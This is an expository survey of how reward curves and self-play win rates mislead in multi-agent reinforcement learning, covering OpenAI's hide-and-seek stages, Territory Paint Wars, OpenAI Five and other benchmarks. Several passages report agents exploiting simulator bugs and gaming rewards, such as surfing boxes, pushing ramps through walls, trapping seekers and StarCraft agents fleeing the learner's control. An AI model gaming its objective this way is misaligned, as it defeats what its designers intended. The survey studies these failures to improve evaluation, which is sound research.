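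The reward curve also did not show when learning had finished. Ramp defence appeared after about 110 million episodes (a more precise count for the default model is 132.3 million, which took 34 hours of training). Baker and colleagues expected this fourth stage to be the last, because it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool, but box surfing appeared about 250 million episodes later. If they had stopped training at the fourth stage, the hiders would have seemed to have won for good.

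### A better defence and a falling reward

The sixth stage shows the clearest mismatch between skill and reward. Hiders learned to lock every box so that seekers had nothing to surf on, yet the hiders' reward kept falling. Baker and colleagues think this is probably because teams of one or two hiders often run out of time to lock all the boxes. Their counts support this explanation. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes during preparation than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

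An average over team sizes can hide such a difference. Suppose that every team stays hidden 40% of the time before anyone learns surf defence. Afterwards, lone hiders stay hidden 20% of the time, pairs 30% and trios 60%. If the three sizes are equally common, the average drops from 40% to about 37%, even though the trios have improved. Plotting the reward separately for each team size would show their improvement.

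But a shortage of time explains only why the hiders' defence was weak, not why their reward kept falling. Against unchanged seekers, a weak defence should have raised the reward slightly or left it flat. The seekers were probably still getting better at surfing. In terms of the split from the first section, the hiders' gain against the old seekers may have been positive but smaller than the loss from the seekers' improvement.

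### Exploits that were discoveries, and exploits that were faults

Box surfing is possible because agents in the simulator move by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they are touching the ground. A seeker drags a box next to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box and pushes itself forward, which carries the box along.

Other exploits never became stages. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, describes an early version of the arena that had no outer limit. Hiders grabbed a piece of wall and ran away from the seekers forever, keeping the wall between them. According to the collection, the hiders would therefore always win, but according to OpenAI's captions, as repeated by Packt Hub, endless running happened "in rare cases". OpenAI's researchers stopped it by adding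 walls and the penalty for leaving the arena.

Both teams also exploited errors in the simulation of contact between objects. Hiders found that pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle sent it through the wall and out of the arena. Seekers learned to launch themselves by running at a wall with a ramp at a certain angle.

Baker and colleagues count box surfing as the fifth stage in their evidence for growing complexity, but their closing discussion also lists it, along with the endless running, as an unwanted exploit of inaccuracies in the environment. These descriptions are compatible, because a strategy can be evidence of growing complexity and still be unwanted.

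Climbing and locking ramps rely on physics that the designers meant to include, but surfing on boxes and pushing ramps through walls don't. The difference matters when transferring a skill to a robot, because a real robot standing on a box can't propel the box by pushing on itself.

A strategy can also be judged by whether the opponent can respond to it. Hiders responded to surfing by locking the boxes, so the contest continued and produced another strategy. Seekers couldn't respond to a hider that ran away forever or bring back a ramp that had left the arena. This second test suits the study's purpose better. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* explains that the programmers didn't care who won and wanted to observe how competition would lead the agents to find and use tools. Surfing served that purpose, while endless running would have ended the experiment.

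The reward depends only on who can see whom, so it doesn't distinguish between ways of staying hidden. If a team stays hidden for all 144 steps, each hider earns 144 whether the team locked the ramps and built a fort, pushed the ramps through the wall, or ran off behind a box in the arena without limits. The seekers' return is −144 in all three cases, so logging both sides adds no information.

A variant of the game shows that the problem doesn't depend on bugs. In it, seekers earned a reward of 3 for each piece of food they collected, and hiders lost the same amount. The researchers hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with long boxes. Seekers collect no food whether they are trapped or shut out by a perfect fort, so both strategies would produce the same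 reward. Baker and colleagues welcomed the trap as further evidence of complex behaviour, but a designer who needed a fort would have considered it a failure.

Dharna and colleagues include a similar case from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. Jakob Foerster told them that in the first experiments without reward shaping, the researchers saw the reward going up and assumed that the agents were learning to win battles. When the researchers watched the games, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the learning program controlled them. The game's built-in program then took control of them and fought fairly well.

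### Counting movements and locks

To follow the stages during training, Baker and colleagues recorded how far boxes and ramps moved and how many of each the agents locked. They kept separate figures for the preparation phase. Each stage increases a different combination:

| | Boxes | Ramps |
|---|---|---|
| Moved during preparation | fort building | ramp defence |
| Moved after preparation | box surfing (slightly) | ramp use |
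| Locked during preparation | fort building, surf defence | ramp defence |

These counts can identify new strategies that the reward can't, because they separate the two teams' actions and don't depend on who is winning. Seekers can't move during preparation, so any ramp that moves then was moved by a hider. Kanitscheider and Edwards relied on the same fact in their single-room arena, where a rise in total ramp movement indicated that seekers had learned to use the ramp, and a rise in ramp movement during preparation indicated that hiders had learned to take it away.

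The counts can also miss differences in behaviour. Baker and colleagues point out that the distance an object moved doesn't show its direction, and that designing good statistics will become difficult and resource-intensive as environments grow. If a hider pushed a ramp through the wall, the statistics would record ramp movement during preparation, just as they do in ramp defence. The lack of a lock would hint at the difference, and the ramp's final position would confirm it.

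Agents can also move objects without a clear purpose. For comparison, the researchers trained agents with count-based exploration, which rewards them for reaching situations they have rarely been in. When the count covered only box positions, agents moved boxes a lot, but in what OpenAI's announcement of the study calls a "seemingly undirected fashion". On a chart of box movement alone, these agents might look similar to those that build forts.

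A more basic limitation is that researchers have to know what to count. Box surfing only slightly increased box movement after the preparation phase, and a reader could easily have attributed the increase to seekers pushing boxes aside. It is convincing evidence of surfing only to someone who has already seen surfing in a recording. Researchers therefore still have to watch the games, although Baker and colleagues expect this to become impractical in larger environments.

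*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* also discusses Elo ratings, which can show more reliably than reward whether new policies beat old ones. But a rating doesn't show whether an agent wins through a new strategy or by getting better at an old one. Hiders that build the same fort faster could gain as many points as hiders that have just learned to lock the ramps.

### Five tests without an opponent

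Baker and colleagues proposed a different measurement, in which the agents learn new tasks outside the game but in the same simulated world. Each task has a single agent, so a change in an opponent can't affect the score. They compared agents trained in hide-and-seek with agents trained from scratch and agents pretrained with count-based exploration.

- **Object counting:** Six boxes move left or right and disappear behind walls, and the agent has to remember how many went each way. The policy stays frozen, and only a small added network learns to read the answer from the agent's memory.
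- **Lock and return:** The agent finds a box in an arena with six rooms, locks it and goes back to where it started.
- **Sequential lock:** The agent locks four boxes in an order that it must discover, using ramps to get between rooms.
- **Construction from a blueprint:** The agent places boxes on one to four marked sites.
- **Shelter construction:** The agent builds a shelter around a cylinder.

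The hide-and-seek agents learned slightly faster and scored slightly higher on lock and return, sequential lock and the blueprint task. On object counting, they did slightly worse than the agents trained to explore. In shelter construction, they reached the same final score as agents trained from scratch but took a little longer.

The last result is surprising because hiders had spent hundreds of millions of episodes building shelters. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that the agents clearly had the skill in the game but couldn't apply it elsewhere after a little more training. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with one another to transfer easily. They think the gains on three tasks came from a useful way of representing objects and space rather than from the skills themselves.

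They also ran the tests on agents saved at each of the six stages. Lock and return improved from stage to stage, and agents from the last stage scored 20% higher than those from the first. Object counting was best in the first stage and then got worse. Scores on the two construction tasks depended little on the stage, and agents that had not yet learned to use any tool did about as well as the others. The tests are useful, but they can't replace the movement counts, because someone who had only the test scores would have seen memory improve but missed the emergence of forts, ramps and surfing.

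Baker and colleagues also froze the policies and recorded the hiders' reward in the same game with more hiders, ramps or boxes than were used in training. The reward declined only gradually, which they interpret as a sign that the hiders coped well with the new conditions. This reward is easier to interpret than the reward during training because neither team was learning, but the seekers faced the unfamiliar conditions too. If the additions confused both teams equally, the hiders' reward would also have stayed stable, so the result is better evidence of the balance between the teams than of the hiders' skill. Adding new objects to matches against a hand-written seeker would be a cleaner test.

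### Simpler arenas and fewer stages

The six stages depended heavily on the environment. In the appendix, Baker and colleagues report how many appeared when they made the arena less varied:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | random | 6 |
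| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | fixed | none | 2 |

The researchers conclude that less randomisation leads to fewer stages and sometimes to cruder strategies. In two of the two-stage runs, hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields. However, fixing the team size and the boxes did not reduce the number of stages as long as there were walls. The number first dropped when the researchers removed the walls, which took away building material as well as variety. Their simpler arena, which had a fixed room and varied only the position of its doors, still produced four stages. The table is therefore stronger evidence for the importance of walls than for the importance of randomising them.

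Runs never reached ramp defence if their batches were a quarter of the default size or smaller, or if the critic saw only what the agents saw. Hiders in such a run might still earn a good reward, because a shelter works well against seekers that haven't learned to use a ramp.

### Replications up to 2026

Later work supports the first four stages fairly well. *SRL* (2023), which presents a system for large-scale training, used the original settings and reproduced the progression as far as ramp defence, up to five times faster than the published figures. This replication isn't fully independent, since Yi Wu worked on both projects. For an arena twice the size, *SRL* plots the number of ramps locked during preparation instead of the reward, which is sensible because that number rises when hiders learn the specific skill. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with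 Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) also describes four stages, in a small arena with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. Neither paper reports box surfing, so the evidence for the last two stages comes mainly from the original three training runs.

The stages may not appear reliably. Kanitscheider and Edwards enlarged the single-room arena from 6 to 9 metres and repeated each experiment with at least eight random seeds. When the objects started in random positions, seekers learned to use the ramp in 60% of runs, and hiders learned to defend against it in only 25%. These differences between runs also make the average misleading. If hiders have mastered ramp defence in a quarter of the runs and haven't begun to learn it in the rest, the average ramp movement could be the same as if hiders in every run were a quarter of the way to mastering it.

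They improved these rates by training a "teacher" that chose where boxes and ramps started. Instead of rewarding the teacher for high student returns, one version used two networks that each predicted a student's return, and rewarded the teacher in proportion to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,|V_1(s_t)-V_2(s_t)|$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the two predictions in state $s_t$. If the predictions disagree, the student probably still has something to learn there. With this goal, all runs reached ramp use and 89% reached ramp defence. Such disagreement could also warn a developer that a flat reward curve doesn't mean learning has stopped, although it wouldn't identify the new skill.

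*Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (Kamal, Niazi and Afzal, 2023) reproduced much less than its title suggests. Its agents could fly, and they clearly learned only chasing and fort building. The paper reports that shelters appeared after 2.3 million steps, instead of 25 million in the OpenAI study by Baker and colleagues, but the OpenAI figure counts episodes of 240 steps each. The gap in steps is therefore far larger than the paper states. It is still little evidence of greater efficiency, because Kamal, Niazi and Afzal rewarded hiders for closing doors and windows and started them on an easy level, while Baker and colleagues gave no reward for building anything.

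As in simple tag's curriculum of faster prey, changes in difficulty complicate Kamal and colleagues' reward curve. The hiders' reward dropped whenever training moved to a harder level, and the last level also gave less reward for each moment spent hidden. The agents also found faults to exploit. Seekers passed through walls at high speed, and hiders wedged themselves into corners to avoid the collision penalty.

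*AgentGarten* (2026) replaced learning from scratch with a pretrained AI model that writes short programs to control its character and keeps notes between rounds. One hider prepared the scene before one seeker took its turn. In the recorded run, hiders built shelters by the fourth round and seekers crossed walls with a ramp by the tenth. At five games a round, these strategies took at most 20 and 50 games to appear, compared with 25 million and 100 million episodes in the original experiment. *AgentGarten* cautions that this isn't a direct comparison of efficiency, since the model started with knowledge of objects and tools. Its training data may even have included descriptions of the 2019 experiment, in which case using a ramp would be recall rather than discovery. Neither the reward nor a count of ramp movements could distinguish between the two.

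## Territory Paint Wars: a steady win rate that hid a collapse

In hide-and-seek, the reward curve didn't identify the new strategies that the agents kept learning. A training log can also fail to show a loss of skill. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) describes an agent that kept winning about half its games against its training partner while its win rate against random play fell from 73.5% to 21.6%. Singh attributes this to competitive overfitting, in which agents trained together become good only against each other. This evidence comes from one unreviewed study of a small game, and the collapse happened in only one run, so the claims need checking.

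### A painting game and its rewards

Two agents, Pink and Green, act simultaneously on a 10-by-10 grid. At each step, an agent moves north, south, east or west, or locks the tile it occupies. Agents paint the tiles they stand on, and an opponent can repaint any tile that isn't locked. After 250 steps, the agent with more tiles wins. Pink starts at (3, 3) and Green at (6, 6). Rotating the board 180 degrees swaps these positions, so they are equivalent.

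In the corrected version of the game, agent $i$'s reward at each step is

$$r_i=0.1\,\Delta\text{tiles}_i+0.5\,\Delta\text{locks}_i+w_i$$

The first term pays for the net change in the agent's tiles and the second for new locks. The last term, $w_i$, is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the final step, and 0 before that. Over an episode, the changes add up to the final counts, so an agent that ends with $T_i$ tiles and $L_i$ locks has an undiscounted return of

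$$R_i=0.1\,T_i+0.5\,L_i+w_i$$

In the sum of the two returns, only the payments for tiles and locks remain. The sum can reach 60, if the agents paint and lock the whole board, and it says nothing about who won. Even the separate returns can be misleading, as an invented game shows:

| | Tiles | Locks | Result | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink | 51 | 0 | wins | 6.1 |
| Green | 49 | 20 | loses | 13.9 |

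A win is worth 2 more than a loss, the same as four locks, so Green loses the game and still earns more than twice as much as Pink.

### Five faults in the first version

After 84,000 episodes of PPO training, Singh's first agents won only 26.8% of games against an opponent that chose among the five actions at random. That opponent is harder to beat than it sounds, because it tries to lock a tile about 50 times per game, and no player can retake a locked tile. An agent that seldom locks tiles could plausibly lose to it.

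Singh found five faults in the program:

- Winning and losing earned no reward.
- At every step, the lock bonus paid 0.05 for each lock placed so far, instead of paying once for each new lock.
- The program judged each action by the discounted sum of all later rewards (a Monte Carlo return), which is a noisy measure over 250 steps.
- The network received raw inputs on very different scales, such as positions from 0 to 9 and remaining steps from 0 to 250.
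- The program declared the agent with the higher total reward the winner, instead of counting tiles.

The lock bonus did the most obvious damage. Five locks placed at step 50 earned $0.05\times5\times200=50$ by the end, while a new tile earned 0.1. By episode 30,000, returns ranged from −10,000 to +10,000. The bonus as Singh describes it can't fully account for this range. An agent that locked at every step, with every attempt counted, would earn only $0.05\times(1+2+\dots+250)\approx1{,}569$, and the bonus couldn't push a return thousands of points below zero. The code probably contained another error, but the bonus was clearly far too large either way.

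Because of the last fault, the program recorded whichever side had collected more reward as the winner, so the bonus distorted even the win rate. In the invented game above, the program would have recorded a win for Green.

Singh's explanation of the third fault is less convincing. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward at the last step counts for only $0.99^{249}\approx0.08$ at the first, so Singh argues that early moves received almost no learning signal. The corrected version uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up the critic's errors:

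$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_k(\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k}$$

Here $V$ is the critic's estimate of the return from a state, and $\hat A_t$ estimates how much better an action was than expected. With $\lambda=0.95$, an error at the last step has a weight of $(0.99\times0.95)^{249}\approx0.0000002$ in the estimate for the first step, far below 0.08. GAE therefore passes less of the final result directly to the early moves. It probably helps because it relies on the critic's estimates, which avoids adding up the random variation of 250 steps.

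### From 73.5% to 21.6%

After correcting the faults, Singh trained a second version. Pink won 73.5% of its games against the random opponent at episode 8,000 but 21.6% at episode 12,000. Its win rate against Green over the latest hundred episodes stayed near 50% throughout.

Random variation in the test games can't explain the drop, because even with only 100 games per test, the difference would have a standard error of about six percentage points. But Singh observed the collapse in only one training run, so nobody knows how often it happens. Ten runs would take only two and a half days on one computer at Singh's reported speed of about 35 episodes per minute.

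Singh attributes the collapse to each agent continually adapting to the other's current policy and losing the ability to play anyone else. This is plausible, and Lowe and colleagues had warned of the same danger. But Pink might also have lost that ability if it had trained against one unchanging opponent. Training Pink against a frozen copy of Green would test this. Matches between the agents saved at episodes 8,000 and 12,000 would also show whether the later agents had become worse against the earlier ones or only against random play.

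It's also unclear what the collapsed agent was doing. Singh's behavioural analysis covers how random the policies were and how well the critic predicted returns, but not how the agents played. Pink may have stopped locking tiles, stayed in one area or done something else. Counts of each agent's tiles and locks would have narrowed this down.

### Why random play rules out a win-loss equilibrium

Singh describes the collapsed pair as being in a Nash equilibrium. If the goal is to win, this can't be right, because Green could have done much better by choosing its actions at random. Green won about half its games against Pink, while a random player won more than three quarters.

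The same conclusion follows from a general property of zero-sum games. Let $u$ be Pink's expected score, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In an equilibrium $(\pi_P^*,\pi_G^*)$, Green's policy makes $u$ as small as possible, so for any other policy $\pi_G$

$$u(\pi_P^*,\pi_G)\ \ge\ u(\pi_P^*,\pi_G^*)=0$$

The value on the right is 0 because the game is symmetric. If Pink were playing an equilibrium strategy, it therefore couldn't lose on average to any opponent, but the collapsed Pink scored about −0.55 against random play.

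This guarantee doesn't hold for the rewards the agents trained on, because those aren't zero-sum. Green might have won more games by playing at random but still earned less reward, for example because it placed fewer locks. The pair could therefore have been in an equilibrium under those rewards. To support that claim, Singh would have had to look for a policy that earned either agent more reward against the other, for example by training a new Green against a frozen Pink.

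### A random opponent in one episode out of five

Singh's remedy, opponent mixing, replaced Green's actions with random ones in 20% of training episodes. Ten runs with different random seeds then averaged a 77.1% win rate against random play, with a standard deviation of 12.6 percentage points and a range from 55.7% to 93.9%.

The improvement is probably real. Singh's significance test treats 21.6% as an exact figure, although it comes from one run. If runs without the remedy vary as much as those with it, the difference is still large:

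$$\frac{77.1-21.6}{12.6\sqrt{1+1/10}}\approx4.2\ \text{standard errors}$$

But it isn't evidence of generalisation, although Singh claims it is. A held-out opponent is one never faced in training, and these agents played the random player in about 2,400 of their 12,000 episodes. The second version had reached 73.5% without ever training against the random player. The remedy seems to keep an agent from forgetting how to beat random play, but it may not help against a human, a hand-written program or an agent from another run.

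Singh also reports a correlation of 0.47 between the self-play and random-play win rates across the ten runs, and concludes that self-play results have some predictive value after the fix. With only ten runs, a correlation this large would arise by chance about one time in six. Logging may also account for part of it. If the self-play figure includes the random episodes, a better result against random play raises both numbers. For example, an agent that wins 50% against Green and 77% against random play would have a self-play figure of $0.8\times50+0.2\times77=55.4\%$.

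To find out which changes mattered, Singh removed them one at a time. Each of these ablations is a single run:

| Version | Win rate against random play |
|---|---|
| All corrections and opponent mixing, mean of ten runs | 77.1% |
| The same, with the seed used for the ablations | 93.9% |
| Without a reward for winning or losing | 87.1% |
| Without opponent mixing | 21.6% |
| Without rescaled inputs | 12.6% |
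| Without GAE | 9.6% |
| First version, with all five faults | 26.8% |

Singh writes in the abstract that each of the five faults contributed critically to the first version's failure. The ablations support this only for the unscaled inputs and the Monte Carlo returns. Adding the reward for winning made little difference, and Singh didn't test the lock bonus or the detection of winners separately. The faulty detection can't have harmed training directly in the first version, since that version gave no reward for winning.

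The run without rescaled inputs has the most misleading training log. By episode 8,400, Pink was winning 97–100% of its recent training games, but at the end of training it won only 12.6% of games against a random opponent. Singh calls this a faster form of the same competitive overfitting. Disengagement seems at least as good a description, because Green was losing almost every game rather than keeping pace, and Pink may have learned to beat an opponent that had become helpless.

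This run and the one without GAE also weaken the case for opponent mixing. Both agents played the random player in a fifth of their episodes but still lost to it in about 90% of games. Practice against an outside opponent doesn't help much if the agent is learning badly for other reasons.

### Testing agents with partners from other runs

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to measure how much agents depend on their training partners. They train the same pair several times with different seeds, then let player 1 from each run meet player 2 from every run. The results form a joint policy correlation matrix. Each entry is the sum of both players' rewards, as in this invented example:

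| | Player 2, run A | Player 2, run B | Player 2, run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, run A | 30 | 18 | 22 |
| Player 1, run B | 20 | 32 | 19 |
| Player 1, run C | 21 | 20 | 28 |

Agents that trained together are on the diagonal, where the average is $\bar D=30$. Elsewhere the average is $\bar O=20$. The proportional loss is

$$R_-=\frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D}=\frac{30-20}{30}\approx0.33$$

In laser tag, one of the games Lanctot and colleagues used, an agent earns a point for tagging the other and the target loses nothing, so the two agents' rewards don't cancel when added together. On a small map, agents trained with Lanctot and colleagues' method lost 5.5% of their combined reward when paired with agents they hadn't trained with. This was 28.7 percentage points less than the loss for independent learners, which therefore lost about 34%.

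The summed reward is useful here because the game stays the same and only the pairings change. In a zero-sum game, however, $\bar D$ is zero, so the formula divides by zero. Using Pink's win rate instead wouldn't help in Territory Paint Wars. If unfamiliar opponents confuse Pink and Green equally, the average win rate is 50% both for agents trained together and for agents trained separately, however badly they play. Matches between the ten runs could show whether the agent that won 93.9% against random play beats the one that won 55.7%, but an outside opponent would be needed to show whether all ten had become bad at the game.

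Lanctot and colleagues' method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), trains agents against a mixture of saved policies:

1. Start with a random policy for each player.
2. Play all saved policies against each other and record the results in a table.
3. Use the table to decide how often each saved policy should serve as an opponent.
4. Train a new policy for each player against that mixture, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

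The method that lost 5.5% was a faster parallel approximation of this procedure. Many training schemes differ mainly in step 3. Ordinary independent learning always uses the newest opponent, while fictitious play spreads the games evenly over older ones. Singh's remedy uses the newest opponent 80% of the time and the random policy from step 1 the other 20%.

### OpenAI Five's past opponents

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, in April 2019, used the same proportions but drew the other 20% from its own past versions. This was a selective form of the hall of fame from coevolution. According to Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the past versions were meant to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent needs only a few strategies to beat its latest version and forgets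 how to play against others.

The program gave each past version $i$ a quality score $q_i$ and chose it with probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{q_i}$. If the current agent beat that version, the score fell:

$$q_i\leftarrow q_i-\frac{\eta}{N p_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of past versions and $\eta$ is 0.01. If the past version won, its score stayed the same. Dividing by $p_i$ compensates for how often the program picks each opponent. If the current agent beats version $i$ with probability $w_i$, the expected fall per game drawn from the pool is

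$$p_i\,w_i\,\frac{\eta}{Np_i}=\frac{\eta\,w_i}{N}$$

The versions that the agent always beats therefore fade from training fastest, while those it still struggles against keep returning as opponents. The scores also measure progress, which a self-play win rate can't do. The faster old versions' scores fall, the faster the agent is improving.

Berner and colleagues also addressed a problem that Singh's shaped rewards did not solve. They subtracted the opposing team's reward from each team's own, which makes any shaping zero-sum. In Territory Paint Wars, this would restore the equilibrium guarantee for the difference in reward but not for winning, because locks would still count toward the reward.

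Berner and colleagues tracked skill against a fixed set of reference agents, on a scale where random play scored zero. To test the system against unfamiliar opponents, they opened it to the public for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games against human teams. People had abandoned 3,140 of the games counted as wins, but excluding those games, it still won 99.0%. This is strong evidence that it could handle opponents it hadn't trained with. It doesn't show how much the past versions contributed, since the team set many details of the system without fully testing the alternatives.

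### Training against one opponent, or against old ones

In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Orsula (2024) more directly compared training against a fixed opponent with training against a pool of past versions. Two simulated robot arms played air hockey in 15-minute matches. One agent trained only against the competition organisers' baseline program. The other trained against a pool of up to 25 saved opponents, which started with the baseline and gained a new copy of the agent every 1,000 episodes.

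In 20 matches against the baseline, the specialist won by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1, while the self-play agent won by 6.1 to 0.2. When the two agents met, the self-play agent won by 14.3 to 0.7. Neither had trained against the other, so this was a held-out test for both, and it reversed their ranking. The result also shows that an agent can overfit to an opponent that never adapts, which supports the alternative explanation of Pink's collapse.

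The training curves would also have led to the wrong choice. The specialist's reward rose, while the self-play agent's reward stagnated for most of its training, although Orsula reports that the self-play agent kept improving. Adding up both players' rewards would have been even less useful. Under the standard settings, the scorer of a goal gained 2/3 and the other side lost 1, and a player lost 1/3 for leaving the puck on its own side too long. The rewards of two players with these settings therefore add up to -1/3 times the number of goals and faults, which is highest when nobody scores or commits a fault.

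A study of the card game Big 2 seems to contradict the case for old opponents. In this four-player game, the first player to get rid of all their cards wins. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained agents against their current policy, against saved earlier versions, or only against "Smart", a hand-written program. Each agent then played 1,000 games against three copies of each test opponent, so a player of equal skill would win 25%. These are the results for PPO:

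| Training opponents | Random | Greedy | Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Saved versions | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Training against the current policy gave the best results, even against Smart. Patwa suggests that training against old versions wastes time on mistakes the agent has already learned to punish, and that a predictable program exposes the agent to too few situations.

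The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the table. Each row comes from a single training run, and the first two rows' results against Smart differ by 2.9 percentage points, which is only 1.3 standard errors. The methods also had unequal amounts of training data. With current-policy training, the agent learned from all four seats, but with Smart it learned from only one. Seats played by saved versions also supplied no training data. All the agents played 320,000 games, so the current-policy agent had roughly four times as many decisions to learn from as the agent trained against Smart. A fair comparison would equalise the number of decisions.

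The study is still evidence against Singh's conclusion that self-play alone isn't enough. The agent trained on current-policy self-play beat all three test programs, none of which it had played during training. One possible reason is that a single network played every seat, whereas Pink and Green had separate networks, each trained on only one side of the game.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka and Schmid also trained without the usual population of opponents. Their agent reached first place on the real-time strategy game's public leaderboard of more than 5,000 players. Training therefore doesn't always require a large pool of opponents, but in both studies the evidence of skill came from opponents outside training.

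### Testing against many opponents

One outside opponent can mislead too. Balla, Long and colleagues (2024), in *PyTAG*, trained agents by self-play on a collection of tabletop games and found that win rates in self-play gave "little insight" because they usually stayed near 50%. They therefore tested the agents every 20,000 steps against three programs. One played at random, one looked a single step ahead (OSLA), and one simulated possible continuations (Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS). These are the win rates late in training for four of the two-player games:

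| Game | Random | OSLA | MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | 91% | 95% | 88% |
| Exploding Kittens | 51% | 49% | 31% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Dots and Boxes (score as reward) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In Dots and Boxes, testing only against random play would have suggested perfect skill. In tic-tac-toe, the agent's 5% win rate against MCTS understates its skill, because it drew about 90% of those games, a good result in a game that two careful players always draw. In self-play, its win rate fell towards zero as it got better. Anyone testing an agent in such a game needs to log draws separately.

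*MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around tests of this kind. Two teams of five fight on maps with obstacles, and the first to reach 20 points with a lead wins. Every agent entering the official tournament must play each of the nine strongest entrants so far. Each pair plays 200 games on five maps reserved for testing, swapping ends after each game so that neither benefits from its starting position. A statistical model converts all the results, including draws, into Elo ratings with 95% confidence intervals.

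The intervals cover only the variation between games played by the same trained agents. They don't show how much the results would differ with a second training run, which is the main gap in Singh's evidence for the collapse. In the official tournament, the organisers run each entrant's training script once.

The organisers publish all entrants, so a new challenger can train against the nine agents it will be tested on, but those nine haven't trained against it. A challenger that specialises against them may therefore enter with an inflated rating. To keep its place, it must then compete against later challengers that it couldn't have trained against.

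In the first tournament, all six learned entrants finished above the three hand-written programs. The winner beat those programs in 579 of 600 games, but it had trained against two of the three. It played 60% of its training games against its current self, 20% against recent copies, 15% against six fixed trained models and 5% against the two programs.

Hawili and colleagues also log up to 11,192 statistics per game. They used these to find that teams trained without a penalty for staying in their own end zone had learned to hide there, and that the healer mostly healed teammates who were already at full health. They added reward terms to discourage both behaviors.

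The ratings rank the entrants against each other but don't measure how good any of them are. The benchmark therefore includes eight nearly lost positions, each with a winning line that the designers have checked. The nine entrants won only 23 of 18,432 attempts, and none did significantly better than random play in any position. The game's lead developer, who controlled all five characters and had unlimited time to think, beat the tournament winner in all three of their games, 21–4, 20–8 and 21–1.

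## Simulated wrestlers and Go programs beaten by unusual opponents

An opponent from another training run can miss an agent's weaknesses because it wasn't trained to find them. A harder test, which Nolfi and Floreano used on their evolved robots, is to freeze the agent and train a new opponent solely to beat it. Other researchers have since done this with simulated wrestlers and footballers, and later with a Go program that plays far better than any human. Some of the new opponents won while lying on the ground, and those that beat the Go program lost to amateurs. The original agents' self-play results had not revealed these weaknesses.

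### Contests between simulated bodies

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, built four contests in a physics simulator. The players are humanoids with 17 powered joints or four-legged "ants" with eight. A winner normally gets +1,000 and a loser −1,000, but the exceptions mean that the two rewards don't always cancel:

| Contest | Aim | Sum of both rewards |
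|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Reach the far side first | 0, or −2,000 if neither arrives |
| You Shall Not Pass | A runner tries to get past a blocker | 0, or −1,000 if the blocker succeeds but falls over |
| Sumo | Knock the other down or push it out of the ring | 0, or −2,000 for a draw |
| Kick and Defend | Score or save a penalty | 0 for a goal, 0 to 1,000 for a save |

In Sumo, the sum rises as draws become rarer. It reaches its maximum of 0 when every bout has a winner, whether the wrestlers are evenly matched or one always wins.

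A humanoid that can't walk will almost never win by accident, so the agents need some other reward at first. Bansal and colleagues rewarded basic skills such as standing and moving forward, then phased this shaping out:

$$r_t=\alpha_t s_t+(1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbf{1}[t=T]\,R$$

Here $s_t$ is the shaping reward at step $t$, and $R$ is the reward for the result, which arrives only at the final step $T$. The weight $\alpha_t$ falls to 0 over roughly the first 10–15% of training. The reward curve is hard to interpret during this phase. For example, an upright humanoid in Sumo gets a bonus of 5 per step at full weight and nothing once $\alpha_t$ reaches 0, so its reward can drop even if it moves exactly as before.

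Bansal and colleagues also trained agents that kept the shaping reward throughout training. The wrestlers learned to stand and move to the centre of the ring, the goalkeepers learned to stay upright without defending, and the kickers learned to carry the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. Agents trained with a shaping reward that was phased out clearly beat them.

### When one side pulls ahead

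At first, each agent trained against the newest version of the other. In Run to Goal with ants, one agent took an early lead and the other never recovered, which is an example of disengagement. This was obvious from the two separate reward curves but would not have been visible in their sum.

Training against randomly chosen old versions worked much better. Bansal and colleagues tested how far back to go by training four Sumo agents for each body through self-play, each with a different range of past opponents, and then playing the four against each other. The percentages are averages over matches with the other three agents, and the remaining bouts were draws.

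| Opponents in training | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Latest fifth of the history | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Latest half | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

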